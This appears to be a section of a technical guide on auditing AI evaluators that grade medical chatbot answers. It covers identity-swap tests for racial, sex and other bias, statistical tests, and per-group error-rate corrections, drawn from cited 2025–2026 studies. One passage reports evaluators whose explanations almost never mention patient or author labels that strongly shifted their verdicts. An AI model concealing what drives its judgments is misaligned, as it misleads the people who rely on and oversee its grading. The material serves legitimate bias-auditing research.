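Panels have so far brought little benefit in the German studies. Pakull and colleagues found that majority voting did not consistently improve on single evaluators. In the study of clinical questions, the best five-model panel had a kappa of 0.695, compared with 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone, even though the researchers selected the panel on the same questions. Shared errors and weaker members may both contribute. Choosing evaluators from different model families is a sensible precaution, but a hospital should check on its own cases that the panel makes fewer errors than its best member.

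## Tests that change the patient's identity and keep the answer fixed

An evaluator can pass every test of order, format, length and authorship and still grade an answer differently because of who the patient is. An identity-swap test looks for this by changing a single attribute of the patient, such as race. It has five steps:

1. Clinicians choose cases in which the attribute has no bearing on good care.
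2. Auditors fix the answer, so that the evaluator receives the same words in every version.
3. They change one attribute of the patient and nothing else.
4. The evaluator grades each version several times.
5. Auditors compare the grades case by case.

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot how to manage pain two days after a knee replacement. One version describes her as a 52-year-old white woman and the other as a 52-year-old Black woman, but the chatbot's advice is identical in both. If the evaluator accepts the advice in the first version and rejects it in the second, either the racial label or chance caused the difference.

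If the chatbot writes a new answer for each version of the patient, the test mixes the chatbot's bias with the evaluator's. Reusing one answer avoids this, but answers often refer to the patient. If auditors change the patient from a woman to a man and the answer still mentions "her knee", it no longer fits the case and deserves a lower score. The simplest solution is to use answers that address the patient as "you".

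The cases must also allow grades to rise or fall. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, audited models that recommend treatment, not evaluators, but their methods are a good guide. On their larger set of cases, they tested 17 configurations, each a model with particular settings. Nine offered an opioid in at least 95 percent of responses for the white male reference patient, so other patients could hardly receive more offers. An evaluator that accepts almost everything could look fair for the same reason. An audit therefore needs a mix of acceptable, unacceptable and borderline answers. In an early pilot, Young and Matthews also stated the patient's own pain rating in each case, and two of the four models copied that number every time. A grading prompt that includes another grader's score could hide bias in the same way, because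 the evaluator might copy the score.

### Where identity enters

| Place | Example of a change | Meaning of a different grade |
|---|---|---|
| The case | The record describes a Black woman or a white woman | The grade depends on who receives the care |
| The person asking | The question carries a different name or uses a different dialect | The grade depends on who asks |
| The author of the answer | A label attributes the answer to a female or a male doctor | The grade depends on who wrote it |

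Auditors need the first two kinds of change to find bias against patients. When a relative or carer writes to the chatbot, auditors should vary that person's identity and the patient's identity separately.

Stating a patient's identity can also have a different effect from implying it, for example with a name. Developers train models to respond carefully when a prompt mentions race or sex, so a label such as "Black woman" may lead to more careful grading than a name would. Young and Matthews expected names to reveal bias that labels hid, but they found no such pattern. Names are still worth testing because hospital records often contain them.

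One name per group is too few, because the effect of a single name could be mistaken for an effect of race or sex. In the study by Young and Matthews, Google's Gemma 3 12B rated other patients' pain an average of 0.133 points higher than that of a white man called Greg Baker, on a scale of 0 to 10. When the comparison was with another white man, Todd Walsh, the difference was only 0.010. Names can also change two attributes at once. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026), a study of evaluators that grade call-center workers, gives replacing "Michael" with "Priya" as an example of a gender change, but this changes the apparent ethnicity too.

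Dialect is harder to vary because a rewrite can alter the medical content. In African American English, "my chest been tight", with stress on "been", can mean that the tightness began long ago. An auditor who adds or removes that phrase may change the reported duration of the symptom. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues had a Claude model check that each rewritten transcript kept its meaning, and they discarded versions that failed. A clinical audit should also have a clinician and a speaker of the dialect read the rewrites. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests graders of essays, mathematics and programming, using writing style as the only sign of the writer's background.

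### Wording the change

The mere presence of an added label can change a verdict. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) added one line of context at a time to descriptions of children in an emergency department. Stating that the patient's language was English changed 19 percent of the urgency ratings from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, mostly to less urgent. Stating that the patient needed an interpreter changed 26 percent, mostly to more urgent. The model gave identical ratings in five repeated runs, so chance does not explain the changes. Comparing only the interpreter version with the unlabeled original would have missed the effect of the English label.

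Both versions should therefore state the attribute, in the same place and in about the same number of words. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) did this in a test of models that make a series of clinical decisions. Every patient description included either "full English" or "limited English". An earlier design mentioned language only for patients with limited English, so the researchers could not separate the effect of language from the effect of extra words.

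Bellibatlu and colleagues also added two controls that an audit of an evaluator could copy. One states an irrelevant personal detail, the patient's eye color. The other gives an invented nationality, because a model may react to a rare word regardless of the group it names. They treat a difference between groups as credible only if it is larger than the effect of each control and of repeating the test with no change.

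In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) put phrases such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" in front of 150 exam questions, using 45 as the default age when a question did not begin with one. A case about a newborn could therefore open with a 45-year-old man. Models changed 20.3 percent of their answers compared with the original questions, but this figure does not measure racial or sex bias, because the added age, the awkward wording and random variation could all have contributed.

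Attributes can also bias a model differently in combination than alone. In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) inserted a patient's sexual orientation, religion or both into 2,364 medical exam questions. The table shows the change in accuracy for two of the nine models tested.

| Inserted identity | Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | OpenBioLLM-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Heterosexual | −1.60 points | −2.65 points |
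| Homosexual | −2.37 | −7.21 |
| Catholic | −1.10 | −1.86 |
| Homosexual and Catholic | −5.58 | −5.10 |

For the first model, the combined effect was 2.1 points worse than the sum of the separate effects. For the second, adding "Catholic" made the loss smaller. Testoni and Calixto emphasize the combinations that did more harm, but others did less, so auditors cannot predict a combination's effect from the separate effects.

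Testing every combination of identities quickly becomes impractical. Four races, two sexes, two types of insurance and two levels of English proficiency make 32 versions of each case. With 200 cases and five runs of each version, the test requires 32,000 gradings. Auditors can instead select a few combinations before the test, based on the hospital's patients and known inequalities in care.

### When identity should change the grade

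The hardest problem in designing these tests is that a patient's identity sometimes matters medically. An assessment of sudden lower abdominal pain that omits a pregnancy test may be acceptable for a 30-year-old man but dangerous for a 30-year-old woman, so an evaluator that gives it the same grade for both patients has made an error. The table gives invented examples for nine attributes.

| Attribute | The grade should stay the same | The grade may need to change |
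|---|---|---|
| Race | Pain relief after surgery | A prescription for carbamazepine without the genetic test recommended for some Asian ancestries |
| Sex | Care of a cut finger | Abdominal pain assessed without a pregnancy test |
| Age | Whether a summary lists the right allergy | The dose of a sedative |
| Income | The urgency of chest pain | A choice between equally effective drugs with very different prices |
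| Insurance | The strength of pain relief | Advice on where to get a routine scan |
| Language | The accuracy of a diagnosis | A discharge plan that does not mention an interpreter |
| Disability | The choice of antibiotic for a sore throat | An exercise plan that assumes the patient can walk |
| Sexual orientation | The diagnosis of arthritis | Sexual health advice, where the patient's sexual history matters more than the label |
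| Religion | The diagnosis of kidney failure | A diabetes plan for a patient who fasts during Ramadan |

Clinicians have to sort the cases before anyone sees the grades. At least two should work independently, and they need to judge each combination of case and attribute, because a case may suit a test of race but not a test of sex. If the grade should change, they also record the direction and the medical reason. Auditors can leave out cases on which the clinicians disagree, or report them separately.

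For *MEDEQUALQA* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), physicians marked the words in each case that decide the diagnosis, such as "left clavicle crepitus", and the researchers then varied only the patient's pronouns. Auditors running an identity-swap test could use such marks to confirm that an edit changed none of the deciding facts.

A general exemption for "clinically relevant" attributes would excuse too much. Bellibatlu and colleagues exempt only changes in particular directions. For patients with limited English, they accept earlier follow-up and more referrals, but not later follow-up or fewer referrals. They allow no exemption for insurance in decisions about urgency or pain relief. They don't exempt age either, because models could do harm both by underestimating older patients' needs and by escalating treatment too far at the end of life. They fixed this list before running the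 models, but they wrote it themselves and no clinicians have approved it.

Clinicians' approval is only a partial safeguard, because clinicians can share the bias that the test is meant to find. Young and Matthews cite an experiment in which half of the white medical trainees believed myths about how Black and white bodies differ, and those trainees rated a Black patient's pain lower. If such beliefs guided the sorting, a biased grade could end up in the "should change" group. Each entry in that group therefore needs a written reason that another clinician can check against current evidence.

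Cases in which the grade should change also help auditors detect an evaluator that ignores most of the case. Such an evaluator will rarely react to the patient's identity, so it would pass the rest of the test for the wrong reason. Aljohani and colleagues checked for this by adding serious symptoms to their cases. The Qwen model they had trained for triage raised the urgency in all 352 cases when they added an active seizure, but changed only about 5 percent of its ratings in response to demographic and socioeconomic labels. To test an evaluator, auditors can add a dangerous error to the answer and check whether the grade falls for every group of patients.

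### Separating identity from random variation

Auditors need a repeat-run baseline here, as in the tests of answer order. In a pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues, a model made six yes-or-no decisions on each of four cases. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people on low incomes, changed 6 of the 24 decisions, but repeating the original description changed 5. Without the repeat, the six changes could have been mistaken for evidence of bias. Even the comparison with the baseline was unreliable, because the model had refused one of the original prompts and the researchers had reworded it only in the version with the original description.

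The study's main experiment ran each of 16 cases ten times. For Claude Haiku 4.5, two runs of the same case disagreed on 8.7 percent of decisions overall, ranging from 2.2 percent for transfers to intensive care to 17.9 percent for caution about controlled drugs, for which the model had received no criteria. An evaluator that grades both safety and tone may need a separate baseline for each, and a high rate of disagreement may be a sign that the criterion is vague.

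A fair baseline also depends on the random seed, a number that fixes a model's random choices where the software supports it. Young and Matthews measured how often Gemma 3 12B changed its decision on strong opioids when they varied the seed, the patient's stated race or sex, or both:

| What changed | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Seed only | 17.9% |
| Identity only | 5.7% |
| Identity and seed | 19.3% |

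The fair comparison is between the first and third rows, which differ by 1.4 points. Comparing the first two rows would suggest that identity hardly matters, because using the same seed suppresses much of the random variation in the second row. In the larger study, changing the patient's identity added a median of 0.5 points, and at most 4.2, to the changes that a new seed produced.

Using the same random seed to grade both versions of a patient can make a test more sensitive, but some services ignore the seed. In half of the 22 configurations that accepted one, matching it did not help. When auditors cannot control the seed, they should grade both versions repeatedly, in random order, so that an unannounced model update does not affect only one group of patients.

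Majority voting reduces random variation but does not eliminate it. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) describes a test in which models answer each version of a question five times, and a bias event is recorded when the majority answer differs between versions. But in Bellibatlu and colleagues' experiment, a majority vote over five runs removed only 39 percent of the disagreement, so two majorities could still differ by chance. If the hospital grades each text only once, an audit that uses voting also tests a different evaluator from the one in use.

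### Why direction tells more than the flip rate

The flip rate is the share of cases in which the verdict changes. Suppose an evaluator grades 200 answers, once with a white patient and once with a Black patient, and clinicians have agreed that race should not matter in any of the cases. Eighteen verdicts change, so the flip rate is 9 percent. Fourteen go from "accept" for the white patient to "reject" for the Black patient, and four go the other way.

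If race had no effect, each flip would be equally likely to go in either direction, like the toss of a coin. The exact McNemar test calculates how often 18 tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4:

p = 2 × (3,060 + 816 + 153 + 18 + 1) / 2¹⁸ = 0.031

The numbers in parentheses count the ways to get 14, 15, 16, 17 or 18 flips in one direction, and the 2 in front covers both directions. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time. The other 182 cases do not enter the calculation. The same flip rate can lead to very different conclusions:

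| Downward flips | Upward flips | Flip rate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 9% | 1.00 |
| 11 | 7 | 9% | 0.48 |
| 13 | 5 | 9% | 0.10 |
| 14 | 4 | 9% | 0.03 |
| 18 | 0 | 9% | less than 0.0001 |

The analysis also has to account for the pairing. If the evaluator accepted 150 of the 200 answers (75 percent) for white patients, it accepted 140 (70 percent) for Black patients. A test that treated these as two unrelated groups of 200 would give a p-value of about 0.26 and miss the difference. A paired analysis estimates a drop of 5 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.9 to 9.1 points.

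Subtracting the repeat-run baseline from the flip rate can still make a large gap between groups look small. Suppose the evaluator accepts an answer 90 percent of the time for a white patient and 80 percent of the time for a Black patient. Two runs with the white patient disagree 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and two runs with the Black patient disagree 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), for an average baseline of 25 percent. One run with each patient gives different verdicts 26 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), so the 10-point gap in acceptance raises the flip rate only 1 point above the baseline.

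Bellibatlu and colleagues give the general rule. If p and q are the chances of acceptance for the two patients, then:

expected flip rate = average repeat-run rate + (p − q)²

The flip rate rises with the square of the bias's effect in each case, so small biases barely change it. If race lowered the chance of acceptance by 5 points in all 200 cases, the flip rate would rise by only 0.25 points. If the same average drop came entirely from 10 cases in which the verdict always changed, the flip rate would rise by 5 points. A flip rate close to the baseline is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator is fair, particularly when the bias might be small and widespread.

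A test of direction can miss biases that cancel each other out. For example, an evaluator might be harsher for Black patients in questions about pain and more lenient in questions about diabetes. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated 300 cases with shifts of 10 points. The McNemar test detected the effect 94 percent of the time when every shift had the same direction, but only 5 percent of the time when half the shifts went each way. Auditors can reduce this risk by naming a few clinical areas in advance and testing each one separately.

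They should also separate acceptable from unacceptable answers, because a downward flip on sound advice penalizes a good answer, while an upward flip on dangerous advice accepts a bad one. An evaluator that is more lenient when the patient is Black can harm Black patients by accepting bad advice about their care.

For numerical scores, or when the evaluator grades each version several times, auditors can average the difference within each case and test those averages. Young and Matthews randomly reversed the signs of the case averages many times and counted how often this produced a difference as large as the observed one. The number of cases stays at 200 however many runs there are. If five runs per case produced 70 downward and 20 upward flips, treating them as 90 independent flips would give a p far below 0.001 and greatly overstate the evidence.

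Finally, testing many attributes produces false alarms. If the comparison above were one of six, the commonly used Holm correction would require the smallest p to be below 0.05/6, or about 0.008, so 0.031 would not qualify. Of the 1,386 comparisons Young and Matthews made, 25 had a p below 0.05, and none remained significant after correction across the whole study.

Young and Matthews also used equivalence margins, because a non-significant result does not show that two groups receive equal treatment. On the larger set of cases, they showed that 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were smaller than a quarter of a point. Their opioid results were less precise. For 9 of 238 comparisons, they could not rule out a difference of 10 percentage points in how often the models offered opioids.

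### What tests of evaluators have found

There is little evidence on evaluators themselves. In the closest medical study, *Trustworthiness of LLMs in Grading and Demographic Fairness in Medical RAG*, four models (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Gemini model) graded answers attributed to a "female doctor" or a "male doctor". The doctor's stated sex made no significant difference. All four models were better at rejecting wrong answers than at endorsing correct ones. The gap was about 9 percentage points for Claude and more than 40 for GPT-4o mini and Llama, so the latter two must have failed to endorse more than 40 percent of the correct answers. An evaluator can therefore pass this test and still be too inaccurate to use.

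The study also changed the patient's gender and ethnicity, using 300 pairs of questions for each, and found no significant differences. But in that part, the models answered the questions rather than grading answers. The researchers used a statistical test for unrelated groups, which can miss differences that a paired test would find.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether evaluators reveal what influences them. Six models compared pairs of texts, 100 from a collection of everyday factual questions and 100 from a creative-writing benchmark. Each text carried an invented label, such as a claim that its author was educated or uneducated. The researchers swapped the labels and measured how much more often a model chose the first text when it had the favored label. They also counted how many of the models' explanations mentioned the label. The table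 shows the creative-writing results for four of the models, in percentage points.

| Label comparison | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3 70B | Claude 3 Haiku | Explanations that mentioned the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New over old text | 16 | 9 | 14 | 71 | 0–1% |
| Human over AI author | 16 | 7 | 11 | 25 | 0% |
| Educated over uneducated author | 8 | 19 | 46 | 65 | 1.5–5.5% |
| Older over younger author | 8 | 7 | 15 | 29 | 0% |
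| Male over female author | −2 | 1 | −2 | −6 | 0% |
| Black over white author | 0 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 0% |

The explanations almost never mentioned education or age, although both labels had large effects. On the factual questions, education came up more often in the explanations of two other models, Qwen3 235B (76 percent) and Gemma 3 27B (58 percent). But ethnicity also came up in 46 percent of Qwen's explanations, although the ethnicity label shifted its choices by only 3 points. Explanations can omit a label that had a large effect or mention one that had little, so reading them cannot replace an identity-swap test.

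The effects of gender and ethnicity were small, but the data do not quite support Marioriyad and colleagues' conclusion that the evaluators were effectively neutral on both. The published shifts are net figures, in which opposite changes cancel out. A shift of 8 points could mean that eight verdicts changed, all in the same direction (p = 0.008), or that 14 changed one way and 6 the other (p = 0.12). A shift of zero could result from many changes that balance each other. The study is also not medical, its models are old by late 2026, and its labels describe the author of a text instead of a patient. Its results still suggest that a clinical audit should vary signs of education and social status as well as race and sex.

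In the larger call-center study, Mayilvaghanan and colleagues had eighteen models answer yes-or-no questions about workers' performance in 3,000 real transcripts. Between 5.4 and 13.0 percent of verdicts changed when the researchers altered details that should not matter. These included the worker's apparent gender, ethnicity, religion or disability, as well as politeness and past performance. This flip rate counts changes in either direction and does not adjust for random variation. Ayyagari found that some evaluators changed up to 10 percent of their verdicts when the same test was repeated, so a large part of the effect could be noise. Instructing the models to be fair helped only modestly.

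Aljohani and colleagues had similar trouble with instructions. Their prompt told models to ignore details including race, language and insurance, yet adding a patient's race or language changed 53 percent of the urgency ratings from gpt-oss-120b, even though its ratings had been identical in repeated runs. Pakull and colleagues tested the same model as an evaluator. Rating urgency is a different task from grading answers, but a hospital should not assume that a prompt instruction will prevent bias.

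*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes a test that is close to pointwise grading. Researchers pressed seven models to score a patient's pain from a transcript that contained no information about it, and changed whether the patient was Black or white. They detected no bias, but several models produced fewer than six pairs of scores. With five pairs, the two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/2⁵, or 0.063, even if every difference goes the same way, so the test could not have found a significant difference for those models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average gap of a full point, based on two pairs.

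Researchers also use evaluators to study bias in other models, and an evaluator's own bias could distort the findings. Testoni and Calixto used GPT-5 mini to judge open-ended answers about patients of different sexual orientations. It agreed with a clinician on 89 percent of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.78, but it could still have graded answers about one group more strictly. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to look for stereotypes in medical explanations. It raised 3,128 flags, 1,932 of them in a category called "Other", and no clinician checked them. If an evaluator can see the patient's identity, a lower score for one group may come from worse answers or from harsher grading. Researchers can remove the identity from the grading prompt when it is medically irrelevant, or run an identity-swap test on the evaluator first.

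## Tests of whether the evaluator is equally accurate for every patient group

An evaluator can pass every identity-swap test and still make more mistakes about one group of patients than another. A swap changes only one stated attribute in a record, but real groups also differ in their diseases, their language and the quality of their records. Suppose a hospital's Spanish-speaking patients often have shorter notes because they describe their symptoms through an interpreter, and many have complicated diabetes. An evaluator that is less accurate on short notes or insulin doses will misjudge more answers about these patients. Changing "speaks English" to "speaks Spanish" in a detailed record about a sprained ankle would not reveal this.

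*A CALLM JUDGE IS A BETTER JUDGE* (2026), which proposes a method for correcting evaluators, makes the same distinction. It defines bias as a systematic gap, within a group of cases, between the evaluator's confidence that an answer is better and how often people prefer that answer. This gap can exist even if no verdict changes in a swap.

The evidence that these differences affect evaluators is indirect. MIT News reported in 2025 that a researcher swapping gender cues in patient notes found that formatting errors, such as extra white space, also changed language models' responses. Notes from an overstretched clinic may contain more of these errors. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), medical experts tended to notice clinical and linguistic errors, while evaluators relied more on overlap with the reference answer. Such an evaluator may do well on textbook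 cases and badly on patients who need something other than the textbook answer. Li, Li and colleagues also consider evaluators' sensitivity to the language they work in a risk to equity. But none of these findings compares an evaluator's accuracy across patient groups. That comparison requires real cases, and Li, Akhtar and colleagues cite a count in which only 5 percent of language-model studies used real patient data.

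### Measuring error rates in each group

Auditors take a random sample of answers about each group's real cases. Clinicians label each answer acceptable or unacceptable without seeing the evaluator's verdict. The auditors then calculate the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity for each group, along with Youden's J:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is also the share of acceptable answers that the evaluator accepts minus the share of unacceptable answers that it accepts. A perfect evaluator has a J of 1, and one that accepts acceptable and unacceptable answers equally often has a J of 0. The Mayo Clinic evaluator's J across all patients was 0.946 + 0.902 − 1, or about 0.85.

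The table shows invented results for a chatbot that answered 2,000 questions from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 1,600 (80%) | 1,300 (65%) |
| Acceptable answers that the evaluator accepts | 1,520 | 1,235 |
| Unacceptable answers | 400 (20%) | 700 (35%) |
| Unacceptable answers that the evaluator accepts | 60 | 350 |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 95% |
| Specificity | 85% | 50% |
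| Youden's J | 0.80 | 0.45 |

Raw agreement can differ between groups even when the evaluator's error rates do not. If the evaluator had a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 85 percent in both groups, it would agree with clinicians on 93.0 percent of answers in group A and 91.5 percent in group B, only because the chatbot gives group B more bad answers.

Comparing J alone is not enough either, so auditors need to compare sensitivity and specificity separately. An evaluator with a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 65 percent for one group, and the reverse for another, has a J of 0.60 for both. It would let many dangerous answers through for one group and reject many sound answers for the other.

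### How a real gap can disappear

Hospitals usually see only the share of answers that the evaluator accepts. Call this share p, and call the true share of acceptable answers θ. Accepted answers come from two sources. The evaluator correctly accepts some of the acceptable answers, which contributes θ × sensitivity. It also wrongly accepts some of the unacceptable ones, which contributes (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity). Together:

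p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

For the two groups in the table, this gives:

- Group A: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.790
- Group B: 0.65 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.50 = 0.793

The chatbot gives acceptable answers to group A 15 percentage points more often than to group B, but the evaluator accepts about 79 percent of answers for both groups. A hospital that monitored only acceptance rates would conclude that the chatbot serves the groups equally well. About 4 percent of the accepted answers for group A are unacceptable, compared with about 22 percent for group B.

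*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) gives a general rule for the size of this distortion. For each group, auditors take the share of all answers that the evaluator wrongly accepts and subtract the share that it wrongly rejects. The difference between the two groups' net errors is the amount by which the measured gap departs from the true gap. In group A, the evaluator wrongly accepts 60 answers and wrongly rejects 80, a net error of −1 percentage point. In group B, it wrongly accepts 350 and wrongly rejects 65, a net error of +14.25 points. The difference of 15.25 points cancels group A's true lead of 15 points and makes group B appear to be ahead by 0.25 points.

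The measured gap can be wrong even when the evaluator's error rates are the same in both groups. The formula for p can also be written as θ × J + (1 − specificity), so when both groups have the same sensitivity and specificity, the measured gap is J times the true gap. If the evaluator had group A's error rates in both groups, it would measure a gap of 12 points instead of 15. Unequal error rates can also create a false gap. If the chatbot served both groups equally well, the evaluator's lower specificity in group B would raise that group's acceptance rate to 86 percent.

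Crayton tested the rule on types of prompt rather than groups of patients. Six models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists under six kinds of prompt. An automatic scorer, combining fixed rules with a language model for ambiguous cases, marked the responses that contained unsupported claims. In a balanced sample of 288 responses, its overall F1 was 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6 percent for one kind of prompt to 33.3 percent for another. In a separate set of 300 matched cases, unsupported claims were 9.3 points more common under a prompt expressing certainty than under a neutral one by the scorer's labels, but only 2.3 points more common by the reference labels, with an interval that included zero.

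Another language model supplied the reference labels, which weakens this evidence. The false-positive rates also did not differ significantly, since each is based on only 20 to 38 responses. The matched comparison is stronger evidence because the interval for the scorer's overstatement (1.3 to 12.8 points) excludes zero.

How auditors choose the sample also affects measured accuracy. On a sample with extra difficult cases, the F1 of Crayton's scorer was only 0.669. If auditors pick difficult cases from one group and routine cases from another, their sampling will create a difference in accuracy between the groups. Some pipelines send ambiguous cases to a second evaluator, and one group's notes may be vaguer and go there more often. Auditors should therefore measure the accuracy of the combined pipeline in each group and record how often each group's cases go to the second evaluator.

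A small check that pools all patients cannot replace a test of the evaluator's accuracy in each group. Testoni and Calixto compared only 82 of their evaluator's verdicts with a clinician's, and all nine disagreements could have involved patients from the same group.

### Two ways to correct the acceptance rate

Once clinicians have labeled a sample from each group, auditors can use it to correct the acceptance rate for the many answers that only the evaluator has graded. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It solves the formula for p to find θ:

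estimated θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For group B, this gives (0.7925 + 0.50 − 1) / 0.45 = 0.65, the true share. For group A, it gives 0.80. The denominator is J, so when J is small, a slight error in the estimated sensitivity or specificity changes the result greatly.

Prediction-powered inference skips sensitivity and specificity. It measures how much more often the evaluator accepts answers than clinicians do in the labeled sample, then subtracts that excess from the evaluator's acceptance rate on the remaining answers:

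estimated θ = p − (evaluator's rate in the sample − clinicians' rate in the sample)

Suppose clinicians label 400 answers from group B and accept 260, while the evaluator accepts 317. The evaluator accepts 57 more answers than the clinicians, which is a net error of 14.25 percentage points. Crayton's rule subtracts this error from the evaluator's acceptance rate of 79.25 percent, which gives the clinicians' rate of 65 percent.

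A refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the evaluator's verdicts receive:

estimated θ = clinicians' rate in the sample + λ × (p − evaluator's rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the ordinary version, and setting it to 0 uses only the clinicians' labels. Auditors choose the λ that makes the estimate most precise, so a poor evaluator gets little weight.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. The table applies the published formulas to the two groups, assuming that clinicians label 400 answers per group and that the evaluator grades so many more that p is almost exact.

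| Method | 95% margin, group A | 95% margin, group B |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' labels alone | ±3.9 points | ±4.7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±3.1 | ±7.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.6 | ±4.2 |
| PPI++ | ±2.4 | ±4.0 |

The evaluator is most useful for the group it grades well. For group B, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than an estimate from the clinicians' labels alone, and even PPI++ narrows the margin of error by less than a point.

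Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, found a similar limit on general exam questions. They had models check one another's answers and tested whether a Rogan–Gladen correction would need fewer human labels than checking a random sample by hand. The correction needed fewer in only 6 of 56 pairings on one benchmark and in none on another. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the right verdict on 84 percent of GPT-5.5's answers, but correcting for its errors would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. The 84 percent was high partly because most of GPT-5.5's answers were right.

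Rogan–Gladen's one advantage over prediction-powered inference is that it still works when auditors add extra unacceptable answers to the labeled sample, as they sometimes do to measure specificity better. If half of group B's labeled answers were unacceptable, the evaluator would accept 72.5 percent of the sample and the clinicians 50 percent. Prediction-powered inference would subtract the 22.5-point difference and estimate 56.8 percent, below the true 65. Rogan–Gladen would still give 65 percent, because sensitivity and specificity do not depend on the mix of good and bad answers. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. Auditors who use prediction-powered inference need a random sample, or weights that restore the original mix.

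### Why each group needs its own error rates

Labeling a sample from every group is expensive, so a hospital may be tempted to measure the evaluator's error rates once and apply them to everyone. If it corrects group B's acceptance rate with group A's error rates, the estimate becomes:

(0.7925 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.80 = 0.803

Group B then appears to receive acceptable answers 80.3 percent of the time, slightly more often than group A. Pooling the labels from both groups gives a specificity of 62.7 percent and corrected shares of acceptable answers of 72.3 percent for group A and 72.7 percent for group B. The average of these shares is correct, but they still don't show the true gap between the groups.

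Applying the same assumed sensitivity and specificity to both groups could not reveal it, because the corrected gap is then just the difference in acceptance rates divided by J. If the acceptance rates are equal, the corrected gap is zero whatever the value of J. The hospital would also be more confident in the wrong answer because it had applied a correction.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, May 2026) showed that reusing error rates can cause worse errors than hiding a gap. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a general exam benchmark with known answers. Two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each small model's reasoning without its final answer and judged whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. In biology, Gemma 3's accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The table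 shows Gemma 3's estimated lead in percentage points.

| Method | Evaluator: Mistral Large | Evaluator: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |

When each evaluator's error rates were assumed to be the same for both models, both evaluators put the better model far behind, with 95 percent intervals that excluded zero. Mistral Large had accepted 98.8 percent of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6 percent of Gemma 3's, and its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma 3. With separate error rates for each model, the intervals included zero but were very wide, running from about −64 points to +35 or more. PPI++ correctly ranked the better model first but overstated its lead.

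The mathematics results show that failing to find a difference in J between two groups is not enough reason to share error rates between them. The two models were almost equally accurate, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero. Estimates using shared error rates still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one evaluator and 5.7 with the other, and the intervals for both gaps excluded zero.

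Fiedler compared models rather than patient groups, so applying these results to patients is an inference. The algebra also applies to patient groups, because it requires only two sets of answers on which the evaluator has different error rates. But the distortion may be smaller, since an evaluator's error rates could differ less between patient groups than they did between these models.

The CALLM method adjusts the evaluator's confidence in each verdict rather than a group's total. It uses human labels to find groups of cases in which that confidence is systematically too high or too low, then corrects many groups at once. It can correct some groups that nobody has named, but its mathematical guarantee is stronger for groups it receives as input. It reduced errors on five benchmarks of human preferences, where the groups reflected features of the answers, such as length and the model that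 wrote them. A hospital could try this with patient groups, but it would still need clinicians to label cases from each group.

### Whether a model can replace human annotators

Labeling takes so much time that researchers have asked whether a language model could do it, particularly for finding bias. *Evaluating Differences in GPT-4 Treatment by Gender in Healthcare Applications* (Pan, 2025), an MIT master's thesis, tested this on gender. Human annotators assessed GPT-4's responses to medical questions and to versions of the same questions with the patient's gender changed. GPT-4 recommended supportive resources more often for women and emergency care more often for men. It also tended to understate urgency for female patients and overstate it for male patients.

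Pan then had language models annotate the responses. Their annotations differed from the human ones in inconsistent ways, especially on whether a response contained an error and which of two responses was more urgent. The human annotators had found a gender disparity in urgency, among other areas, so a study relying on model annotations could have missed it or misjudged its size. The differences in treatment also followed the original patient's gender. This suggests that the questions contained other signs of gender, or differences in the medical problems themselves, that changing the stated gender did not remove.

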